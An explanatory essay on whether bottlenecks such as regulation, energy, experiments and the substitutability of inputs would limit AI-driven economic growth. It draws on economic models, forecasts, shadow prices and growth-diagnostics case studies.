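# How to decide which bottlenecks would limit AI-driven growth

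## The dispute over bottlenecks and why the list stays open

People who work on artificial intelligence often expect it to speed up research and economic growth sharply. Many economists answer that growth will be held back by something other than intelligence, such as drug regulators, the electricity supply, the time that experiments take, or firms that are slow to change how they work. Such an obstacle is usually called a "bottleneck", an input or step whose scarcity limits what more of the other inputs can achieve. The two sides disagree about how fast takeoff would be, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to driving most research or economic growth.

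The sceptical case usually comes as a list. The economist Tyler Cowen gave the standard example in February 2025, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He expects government and subsidised sectors to adopt AI slowly and badly, and they already make up a big and generally growing part of the economy. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would still depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, approved them. Cowen adds slow adopters, employees who hate AI, energy constraints "and much more". He also notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that American growth has seldom strayed far from 2 percent a year. He concludes that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which he calls "very much a guess". Cowen is about as optimistic about the technology as the people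 who build it, so his estimate doesn't rest on doubts about what AI can do.

Five months later, Cowen gave *The Economist* a different list, which his blog reproduced in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). It kept energy, replaced drug approval with regulation in general, and added human stupidity and a shortage of data. A June 2026 post, *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), includes the description of a Cowen keynote in which "human bottlenecks" again limit the gain to a rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. His estimate stayed the same even though the items changed. His reason, as he told *The Economist*, is that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else matter. On that view, each item is only an example, and he can drop any of them without revising his estimate.

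### Levels, growth rates and production functions

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from mixing up the level of output with its rate of growth. A half-point difference in annual growth is small over one year, but over thirty years, growth of 2.5 percent leaves an economy about 16 percent larger than growth of 2 percent would. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to first estimate how much richer society will be in fifteen years, and then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent.

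A technology can raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate permanently. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2023 projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that includes both effects. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and they do 60 percent of all work by value, output rises by 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6). This gain arrives over about ten years and then stops adding to growth. The projection also assumes that faster innovation raises annual growth by a further percentage point, and this effect compounds.

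Explosive growth is a much larger claim. It means growth ten times faster than today's, or roughly 30 percent a year or more for the world as a whole. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous value, which excludes recoveries from a crash. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. This could happen inside a few laboratories before it showed in any output statistic, and a shortage of chips or experiments might stop it, but not a shortage of drug approvals.

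Economists reason about such cases with a production function, a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu use Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines and buildings) and A is the state of technology. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Each doubling of capital alone raises output by only about 23 percent, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Human labour grows slowly, so investment by itself runs into diminishing returns. But if AI systems can do the work of people, firms can increase L by building more of those systems.

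Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth in this model passes 30 percent a year, even with no improvement in technology, if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on estimates of hardware prices and the brain's computing rate. At that cost, a savings rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for Western countries, is enough. The calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain and an AI that can replace labour across the board.

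Claims about bottlenecks are objections to the second assumption. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth more alongside the other. The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, and the economy only doubles. This happens if, for example, each activity initially takes half of all working time and people want the two products in fixed proportion. Output that used to take an hour then takes thirty minutes of building and eighteen seconds of writing.

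### The spread of forecasts

The lowest prominent forecast comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20 percent of American tasks are exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The average saving is 27 percent of labour costs, or about 14 percent of total costs. Multiplying the two gives a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over the decade in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median about ten times as high. Their comparisons of AI with electricity and the computer boom of the 1990s gave even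 higher figures.

Newer work has filled in the middle of the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, built for the Anthropic Institute, that turns assumptions about AI into paths for the American economy. It attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. Moll and Imas likewise call their figure a reasonable baseline rather than a forecast.

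| Source | Date | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | to 2100 | about even odds of explosive growth |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | under 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 10 years | 0.68 points a year from the task formula; 0.8 to 1.3 from history |
| Cowen | February 2025 | open | 0.5 points of extra growth a year |
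| Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | to 2050 | median growth of 2.5% a year; economists expect 3.5% if AI progress is rapid |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% a year; above 10% "extremely unlikely" |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | to 2030 | from under 0.5 extra points to growth of 15% a year |

Bottlenecks explain only part of this spread. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by a factor of ten, even though they use the same formula, because they disagree about how many tasks AI affects and how many are worth automating. Forecasts also cover different periods, so one for the ten years after 2024 and one for the rest of the century can differ and both be right.

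*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the gap between forecasts of 3 or 4 percent growth and forecasts of 30 percent largely to how seriously each camp takes weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly. The survey by Karger and colleagues supports this. They asked respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and that autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days. Economists who accepted the premise still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent. Most of the disagreement among experts came from their beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from their beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

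Current data do not yet show which camp is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, although investment in data centres has risen steeply. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted labour-market effects are consistent with both modest change and the very beginning of extreme change. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

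### Obstacles and workarounds without end

A sceptic who loses one obstacle can name another. The Gradient's 2023 essay comes close to stating this as a rule. It concedes that AI may not need to solve every open research problem on its list, then says that "we cannot yet definitively dismiss them, thus adding to our bottlenecks". If an obstacle counts until somebody disproves it, the list can only grow. Much of the essay is about shortcomings of AI itself, such as clumsy robots and a poor grasp of cause and effect. Cowen's list of February 2025 has none of these. Different people wrote the two lists, so nobody changed position, but an optimist who had answered every technical point in the essay would still have faced all of Cowen's objections.

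Optimists have a matching argument, that more intelligence will find a way around bottlenecks. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and growth, made a careful version of it in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He argued that investors and a vastly larger supply of thinking will concentrate on whichever tasks hold growth back, and that difficulty in replacing human labour would probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. Clancy replied that the incentive to automate scarce labour has existed for a long time. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century and research budgets swelled, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent.

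The looser versions are harder to answer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who held in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming and that it did not matter that nobody could yet predict the technical path to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology levels off, but one that improves faster then takes over. Under that theory, a technology that stalls confirms the pattern as well as one that thrives.

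Fisher and Severini conclude that the questions dividing the camps have answers "not liable to scientific proof". That seems too strong, and their own article contains a counterexample. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a sceptic who fits S-shaped curves to historical trends, predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States it now stands near 92 percent. Because Modis gave a number, people could check his prediction and find that it was wrong.

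Erdil and Besiroglu make the same demand of the sceptics, complaining that many arguments against explosive growth "lack quantitative specificity". Besiroglu gave a figure in his debate with Clancy, saying that to rule out explosive growth, a sceptic must show that AI cannot do roughly 25 percent of tasks or more. Moll responded with a bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, with Moll and one ally betting against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year before. The stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a probability of 20 percent. The contract names the official data series, excludes rebounds from recession, and specifies that only humans count as population, even if statisticians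 start to include AI systems. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, which *Explosive Growth Bet* reprints, uses the 130 percent threshold for world output and runs to January 2043.

Such bets test a forecast of growth, but they reveal little about any particular bottleneck. Moll would win the bet if growth reached 8 percent a year, four times the American average of the past century. If growth stays at 2 percent, nobody will learn from the bet whether energy, regulators or reluctant employees were responsible, or whether AI stopped improving. A claim about one obstacle needs its own figures. Cowen's point about medicines would become testable if he predicted, for instance, that a tenfold rise in promising drug candidates by 2032 will raise yearly approvals by less than 50 percent. The optimist would then need to give an equally definite reply, naming a way around the regulator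 and the year by which it will work.

### Four claims under one word

Even when people give figures, they may mean any of four things by "bottleneck". The mildest is a delay, where rapid growth starts later but is otherwise unchanged. Cowen's comparison with electricity supports this kind of claim. A lag does not necessarily reduce the growth rate much. When Erdil and Besiroglu added a lag of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them, predicted growth fell only slightly.

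In a one-time slowdown, the economy loses part of its gain and then grows at its old rate from a lower level. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, whose work Cunningham summarises, estimated that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30 percent. How long a loss like this sets the economy back depends on how fast it is growing. If output is 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, the economy is about five years behind at 2 percent annual growth and about five months behind at 30 percent.

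A ceiling is the most that output can reach when one input is fixed and all the others are unlimited. In The Gradient's economy of opinion pieces and buildings, infinitely fast writing would exactly double output. Sceptics tend to argue that a ceiling exists, but the dispute is about how high it is. Besiroglu thinks automation could multiply output by ten or even a hundred with a quarter of tasks still beyond AI. At 30 percent growth a year, output takes almost nine years to multiply by ten, so a ceiling at that height would allow most of a decade of explosive growth.

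The remaining claim is that output rises without limit but the growth rate stops increasing. Clancy illustrates this with a simplified model in which invention requires every one of many tasks. Machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, which frees 1 percent of the workforce to help with the rest. But invention also gets harder, so each task needs 1 percent more hours every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at a steady 2 percent however fast the machines are. Growth would accelerate only if the economy automated tasks much more quickly or automated all of them.

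Cowen's list mixes these claims. Slow diffusion is a delay. A regulator with a fixed capacity to review drugs limits approvals for as long as that capacity stays fixed, and the growing weight of slow sectors works against acceleration. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Proof that AI will need fifteen years to spread through the economy would nearly settle the 2033 bet but barely change Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds for 2100.

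## What it means for a constraint to bind, and how to test it

An obstacle matters to growth only if it binds, meaning that output would rise if the obstacle eased. Economists measure this with a shadow price, the extra output from easing a constraint by one unit. A shadow price of zero means that the constraint is slack, so easing it would not raise output.

### Three limits on one process

Suppose a laboratory tests new battery materials. Each test takes one hour of design work by an AI system, four hours in a furnace and two hours of a technician's time. In a week the laboratory has 1,000 hours of AI time, 160 furnace hours and 120 technician hours. That is enough AI time for 1,000 tests and enough technician time for 60, but the furnace can handle only 40, so the laboratory completes 40.

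| Change | Tests per week | What binds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Furnace |
| Ten times as much AI time | 40 | Furnace |
| Twice as many technicians | 40 | Furnace |
| A second furnace | 60 | Technicians |
| A second furnace and twice as many technicians | 80 | Furnace |
| Unlimited furnaces and technicians | 1,000 | AI time |

An extra furnace hour allows a quarter of a test, so its shadow price is 0.25 tests. If each test is worth $2,000 to the laboratory, it should pay up to $500 for that hour. It should pay nothing for more AI or technician time, because neither would allow any extra tests.

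A second furnace adds 160 furnace hours, but only the first 80 increase output, because technicians become the limit once the laboratory has 240. Beyond that point, the shadow price of furnace time is zero, and that of a technician hour rises from zero to half a test. Multiplying the original shadow price by all 160 new hours would give 40 more tests, but the laboratory gets only 20. At exactly 240 furnace hours, both limits bind, so losing an hour of either would reduce output, but adding more of only one would not increase it.

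Let Y* be the highest output the laboratory can reach and b_j the available amount of input j. The shadow price of input j, also called its Lagrange multiplier, is λ_j = ∂Y*/∂b_j, the rate at which Y* rises with b_j. At the best plan, λ_j times the unused amount of input j is zero, so an input that is not fully used has a shadow price of zero.

The laboratory follows a fixed recipe, so the switches are abrupt. In the production function that Erdil and Besiroglu use, more labour or capital always raises output at least a little, so no input is ever completely slack and binding is a matter of degree. Real economies lie somewhere between these cases, depending on how easily one input can replace another.

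Cowen's argument about medicines implies that the shadow price of drug ideas is close to zero and the shadow price of regulatory review is high. Somebody could check both today.

### Bottlenecks today and bottlenecks in the limit

Some economists define bottlenecks by what happens in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy where computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if, on every path where output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the extra output from one more unit of it also grows without limit. His examples of likely bottlenecks include energy production, logistics and science. He calls all other work supplementary, and suggests hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

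A task can be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense without binding today. Laboratory testing cannot expand indefinitely unless design, furnace time and technician time all expand, so all three are bottlenecks, but only furnace time binds this week. A task can also bind without being a bottleneck in this sense. A company that loses sales because it has too few support staff would gain from hiring one more, so customer support binds now, but it isn't a bottleneck if the economy could still grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of support work.

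Under Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, output can grow without limit while the amount of a bottleneck task stays fixed, as long as the task becomes ever more valuable. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out a case in which machines never learn to do some essential physical tasks. If physical tasks carry half the weight in production and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, Bara's formula gives output growth of 10 to 11 percent a year, even with no extra physical workers and no improvement in their productivity. Proving that some task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense is therefore not enough to show that growth will be slow.

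Whether a task is a bottleneck depends on the assumed production function. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe a function in which tasks are imperfect substitutes but none is a bottleneck, because expanding any one of them can increase output indefinitely. They also point out that Restrepo's model counts only labour and computing power as inputs. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth after machines had taken over every task.

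Restrepo's main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, after which output grows at the same rate as computing power. His account of the transition is more useful for a dispute about the next ten or twenty years. He describes two extreme cases. If computing power binds, people already know how to automate a task but wait until there is enough computing power to make it worthwhile. Total wages then rise smoothly, and the shadow price of computing power falls steadily. If algorithms bind, computing power is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as they learn how. Wages in particular occupations then jump up or down, and the shadow price of computing power can jump up because there are more tasks for computers to do. Tracking wages and this shadow price would therefore help show which constraint was binding. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, in which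 a shortage of computing power limits the automation of some tasks and a lack of capable AI limits the automation of others.

### Growth diagnostics

Development economists faced a long list of obstacles to growth well before the dispute over AI. Many poor countries adopted broad packages of market reforms in the 1990s, but growth often didn't follow. In response, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed a method in *Growth Diagnostics* for choosing which reforms to make first when the full list of necessary reforms is "unknowable".

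The method concerns distortions, which are gaps between an activity's value to society and its value to the people who do it. A tax on investment creates such a gap, and so does the ease with which rivals copy a new product. Each distortion has a multiplier λ, the direct gain in welfare from narrowing the gap slightly. But narrowing one gap can widen others. Suppose tariffs protect both steel and cars. Cutting only the steel tariff removes one distortion, but it also makes the protected car industry more profitable and draws more resources into it. The total effect is the direct gain plus or minus such side effects, and can be a loss.

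Removing all distortions at once would work, but a government would need a complete list and the power to act on every item. Governments commonly carry out whatever reforms are feasible, on the theory that every reform helps and more reforms help more. Hausmann and colleagues call this the "laundry-list approach". It can fail because a reform's side effects can outweigh its direct gain. Starting with the largest distortion is no safer, because a heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little harm in a country where few people want to invest. Hausmann and colleagues therefore rank constraints by λ, the direct gain from easing each one. Economists can seldom calculate a reform's side effects, but these are less likely to cancel a large direct gain than a small one.

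Hausmann and colleagues start from a few proximate causes of growth, so they don't need a full list of obstacles to rank by multiplier. In their simple model, growth is proportional to r(1 − τ) − ρ, where r is the return on investment, τ is the share of that return that investors expect to lose to taxes or expropriation, and ρ is the cost of finance. Any obstacle to growth has to lower r, raise τ or raise ρ, even if nobody has thought of it yet. An analyst can therefore find out which of the three is holding back growth before looking for the causes. A low return, for example, might come from bad roads, a shortage of skilled workers or poor access to technology.

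Brazil and El Salvador were the first test cases. Both reformed extensively in the 1990s and then grew slowly from 1998 to 2003, Brazil by 1.4 percent a year and El Salvador by 2.6 percent. Both also saved little, 18.7 percent of national income in Brazil and 15.6 percent in El Salvador, so a shortage of savings was a plausible explanation for slow growth in each country.

The price of borrowing, along with other evidence, led Hausmann and colleagues to conclude that Brazil had more good investments than money to pay for them, whereas El Salvador had money but few good investments. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30 percent after inflation. The country paid about 12 percentage points more than the United States government to borrow abroad, and it already owed foreigners 4.6 times its annual exports. El Salvador had a good credit rating and the lowest lending rates of 16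 Latin American countries, and its banks had enough spare money to lend to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans working abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed.

By this diagnosis, Brazil's high taxes, poor infrastructure and insecure property rights were not the binding constraints, because returns on investment were high anyway. Easing those problems would mainly have increased the demand for scarce savings and pushed interest rates up further. In El Salvador, the authors blamed a shortage of new products worth investing in, after the country had lost its cotton industry and coffee had fallen into crisis. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, including taxes, economic instability, property rights and infrastructure. That method works only if the list of possible explanations is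 complete, so their argument about El Salvador is weaker than their argument about Brazil.

The Dominican Republic went through the same change as the laboratory with a second furnace. Modest reforms and special arrangements for tourism and export factories started a decade of fast growth. Weak bank regulation became much more costly once the banks grew large. A banking crisis followed, and the government took on bank losses worth more than 20 percent of national income. In the authors' terms, the shadow price of weak institutions rose as the economy grew.

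### Four field tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) develops four tests of whether a constraint binds. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies them to workers' skills. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) uses them to review the evidence on electricity in 55 diagnostic studies of 48 countries.

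Analysts first check whether the shadow price is high. If skills are scarce, for example, employers should pay a large premium for them. Economists estimate that premium by relating the logarithm of workers' pay to their years of schooling and experience. An additional year of schooling typically goes with 5 to 8 percent more pay, although estimates range from 1 to 20 percent. High returns to a degree suggest a real shortage if graduate unemployment is low, but if it is high, they may mean that many degrees are of poor quality.

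Official prices can be useless for testing whether a constraint binds. McCulloch and Zileviciute conclude that a high electricity tariff is not necessarily a sign of a binding constraint. Where a government subsidises electricity and the power often fails, the tariff is low even though electricity is scarce. The cost of the alternative is a better guide. In Uganda, power from a private generator costs two to six times as much as power from the grid, so firms that run generators must value reliable electricity at least that highly.

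Another test is whether output changes when the constraint does. After an uprising in 1994, the Mexican government spent heavily on Chiapas, the country's poorest state. The schooling gap between Chiapas and the rest of Mexico narrowed from 3.2 years for people born in 1965 to 2.2 years for those born in 1987. If schooling had been the binding constraint, incomes should have started to catch up. Instead, from 1990 to 2010, wages relative to the rest of the country fell by 35 percent in agriculture, 20 percent in trade and 18 percent in manufacturing. Santos and Hani treat this as suggestive evidence that schooling is not the main cause of the income gap.

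A positive result on this test is harder to interpret. Schooling and income both rose quickly in Thailand, but Japanese firms were also building factories there at the time. Better schools can also take one or two decades to improve the workforce. The evidence on electricity is mostly estimated losses, such as at least 5.6 percent of national income in Ghana. These estimates are weaker evidence than an observed rise in output after the supply improved. Tanzania grew by more than 7 percent a year for several years with only 24 percent of its people connected to electricity. This is compatible with the estimated losses, because power cuts can lower the level of output without preventing rapid growth. Growth also increases the demand for power, so a shortage may be a result of growth.

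If a constraint binds, people should also be paying to get around it. Panama's economy was among the ten fastest-growing in the world between 2005 and 2015, and its booming service industries needed skills that few local workers had, so companies hired foreigners. By 2010 foreign workers earned 47 percent more than Panamanians with comparable schooling and experience, and foreign managers earned 70 percent more. Few employers would pay that much extra if local workers could do the same jobs.

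However, firms' efforts to get around a suspected constraint can be ambiguous evidence that it binds. A firm may train its staff because it cannot find skilled people, or simply because training is profitable. In Ecuador, 74 percent of firms offered formal training in 2017, the third-highest share in the world, but fewer than 5 percent called an inadequately educated workforce a major obstacle. In Chile, where only 58 percent of firms offered training, 22 percent named the workforce as their biggest obstacle in 2010.

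The remaining test is to look at who does well. Santos and Hani give the example of a desert, where a visitor who sees many camels and no hippos can guess that water is scarce. Likewise, if skills are the binding constraint, industries that need few skilled workers should do better than those that need many. In South Africa, exports are higher in industries that use less skill and more capital. This is consistent with a skills constraint, since apartheid had confined most Black South Africans to inferior schools. But the apartheid state also subsidised the use of capital, so part of the pattern may be left over from that policy.

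These results mean little if they cover only one constraint. Santos and Hani stress that skills bind only if they are scarcer than the other inputs to production. A convincing case that regulation will limit AI-driven growth would therefore have to compare regulation with other possible constraints, such as energy or the time experiments take.

### Where the tests fall short

A shadow price is a slope at today's quantities, but debates about takeoff concern changes of tenfold or more. If production has diminishing returns throughout, the slope still sets an upper limit, because the gain from loosening a constraint can be no larger than the shadow price times the amount of loosening. The second furnace, for example, added 20 tests, fewer than the 40 the slope predicted. Restrepo proves a related result, that with algorithms and the workforce held fixed, the shadow price of computing power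 never rises as computing power grows.

The rule fails if more of an input also improves technology. When Restrepo assumes that AI can do scientific research, extra computing power speeds up discovery, and each discovery raises what every computer can produce, so returns to computing power increase. Many believers in fast takeoff expect this situation. Today's shadow price of computing power could then greatly understate the gain from adding more.

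Today's prices also don't show which constraint will bind next. The shadow price of technician time was zero until the laboratory had enough furnace time. To predict the effect of a very large change, the manager would need to know the separate capacities of 1,000, 60 and 40 tests. An economist would also need to estimate how much output each input could support if AI made others abundant. In *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, a review of diagnostic methods, Lippolis (2022) advises combining growth diagnostics with broader methods that look further ahead.

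Testing whether a rule binds means looking at queues and avoidance instead of prices, because nobody sells drug approvals or planning permits on an open market. In the Kyrgyz Republic, connecting a business to the electricity grid could take 159 days and seven procedures, and cost 24 times the average annual income. Panama let firms in one special zone exceed the usual 10 percent cap on foreign workers, and 251 firms joined. That number overstates the burden of the cap, since the zone also offered tax benefits. Queues can understate a rule's burden, because no queue forms if the rule is so strict that nobody bothers to apply.

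Several constraints may also bind at once. Of the studies that McCulloch and Zileviciute reviewed, 78 percent identified risks such as corruption, insecure property or taxes as binding constraints, 56 percent identified poor infrastructure, and 40 percent specifically identified electricity. Many identified more than one. This may be correct, since a country can lack both power and roads, just as the laboratory can run out of both furnace and technician time. But if only one of these constraints is eased, output may not change, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that it never mattered.

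Critics suspect that the overlap comes from the method. *Rethinking the growth diagnostics framework*, a 2016 Asian Development Bank blog post republished by the Inter-American Development Bank, argues that the approach "seldom yields 'priorities'" because analysts can show almost any problem to be a major constraint in some context. If so, the method produces the kind of laundry list it was designed to replace.

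Practitioners have also disagreed about the same country. In 2002 the World Bank recommended improving Brazil's investment climate to raise growth, the opposite of what Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco later advised. Sta. Ana (2009), in *Promoting Growth Diagnostics*, compares two diagnoses of the Philippines made within a few years of each other. The World Bank named an overvalued currency, weak tax revenue and the capture of government by elites. The Asian Development Bank named weak revenue, poor infrastructure, corruption and political instability, and the state's failure to correct market failures. Sta. Ana calls the findings similar, and they agree on tax revenue and roughly on corruption. But the government would have worked on its exchange rate if it followed the World Bank and built roads if it followed the Asian Development Bank.

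Felipe and Usui, in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn against using the method indiscriminately. According to McCulloch and Zileviciute's summary, Felipe and Usui object that usable price signals are hard to find and that the branches of the decision tree are not independent. Habermann and Padrutt (2011), in *Growth Diagnostics*, see the method's flexibility as both its strength and its main weakness, because the answer depends heavily on the analyst's approach.

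Hausmann and Rodrik replied with guidance on using the approach as a diagnostic tool and not a recipe. The 2008 guide is called a "mindbook" to distinguish it from a step-by-step manual. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, argues that diagnosis requires pragmatism and has no room for "empirical purism". In these replies, they mostly concede that competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. This is less of a problem when analysts use the tests to rule out a constraint. For example, any analyst would find it hard to reconcile El Salvador's low interest rates and idle bank deposits with a shortage of savings.

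The method's inventors designed it for choosing reforms, which creates a further problem for people who want to forecast growth. None of the 55 studies listed poor geography among the most binding constraints, even though they covered countries such as Nepal, Afghanistan and Zambia. McCulloch and Zileviciute suspect that analysts looked only for constraints that a country could do something about. That makes sense for a finance minister, but a forecaster also has to include limits that nobody can change. Forecasters also cannot test whether output moves with those limits, because the limits have never moved.

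## How far one input can replace another

If AI makes thinking thousands of times more plentiful while machines, energy or experiments stay scarce, the effect on output depends on how easily thinking can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 2 percent more, σ is 2.

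### A formula for the ceiling

The usual production function for this purpose assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, so economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For two inputs, K and L, it is:

Y = [(1 − s) × K^ρ + s × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Output and both inputs start at 1, so a value of 3 means three times the starting amount. If firms have chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, s is the share of total costs that initially goes to L. In the battery laboratory, where the recipe is fixed, σ is 0. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^(1 − s) × L^s, which is the form Erdil and Besiroglu use.

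Now keep K fixed at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the term for K is left. Output approaches (1 − s)^(1/ρ), which is the same as:

Ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If L starts at half of all costs and σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output can at most double. As σ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and so does maximum output.

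| σ | ρ | Ceiling if L starts at a third of costs | Ceiling if L starts at half | Ceiling if L starts at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.33 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.71 | −0.40 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.83 | −0.20 | 7.6 | 32 | 243 |
| 0.91 | −0.10 | 58 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 1.00 | 0 | none | none | none |

Much of the dispute over bottlenecks is about the value of σ. With equal starting shares, raising σ from 0.71 to 0.83 lifts the ceiling from about 6 to 32, and raising it to 0.91 lifts the ceiling above 1,000. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that automating only 13 percent of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth. That figure is based on a σ of 1, which rules out any bottleneck from tasks that only people can do.

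Output can stay well below a high ceiling even after a very large increase in L. At σ = 0.83 with equal starting shares, increasing L 10-fold raises output about 2.8-fold, increasing it 1,000-fold raises output about 10-fold, and increasing it 100,000-fold raises output about 20-fold.

The formula also assumes that the scarce input stays on the same tasks. But when AI takes over some tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the ceiling for this case. If AI can do a share α of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people do the rest, output can reach (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people could produce alone. This equals the earlier ceiling, with α in place of s, multiplied by 1/(1 − α), because each remaining task gets that many times as many workers.

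In Tadepalli's formula, automating half of all tasks with σ at 0 exactly doubles output, as in The Gradient's example of an economy that produces opinion pieces and buildings. Besiroglu claims that automation could multiply output by ten or even a hundred with a quarter of tasks still beyond AI. By the same formula, a tenfold gain requires σ of about 0.4, and a hundredfold gain requires about 0.7. Both values are within the range that economists have estimated for labour and capital.

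### Estimates for labour and capital

Most of the evidence on σ comes from studies of how firms combine workers with machines and buildings. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that these studies almost always find values below 1. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a 2022 meta-analysis. Oberfield and Raval estimated values between 0.5 and 0.7 in 2021, and Young estimated 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025.

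These fairly similar estimates imply very different ceilings on output. Labour has received about 65 percent of income in American private business since 1950. If AI supplied unlimited labour while the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed, output could rise by a factor of 1.6 with σ at 0.3, 2.9 with σ at 0.5, and almost 12 with σ at 0.7. Even the smallest of these gains would be enormous if it came within a few years. None of these ceilings is permanent, because a richer economy would also build more machines.

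Jones and Tonetti also draw evidence from spending on computers. When σ is below 1 and an input becomes much more plentiful, its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently.

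This fits a low σ, although the same share had risen from 3.7 percent during the boom of the late 1990s. A constant σ below 1 can't explain the rise if better and cheaper computers were the only change. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, while improving the machines lowers it. Computers have probably had both effects, so their history supports a σ below 1 but doesn't show how far below.

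### Why substitution gets easier with time

Estimates of σ depend on how much time firms have to adjust. When fuel prices rise suddenly, a delivery company can do little that month except drive less. Over several years it can buy more efficient vans, and over a longer period engineers can design better ones. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson found this pattern in American data on fossil energy. In the short run, firms could hardly replace energy with labour and capital. But energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly when the oil shocks of the 1970s hit, which made substitution much easier over time.

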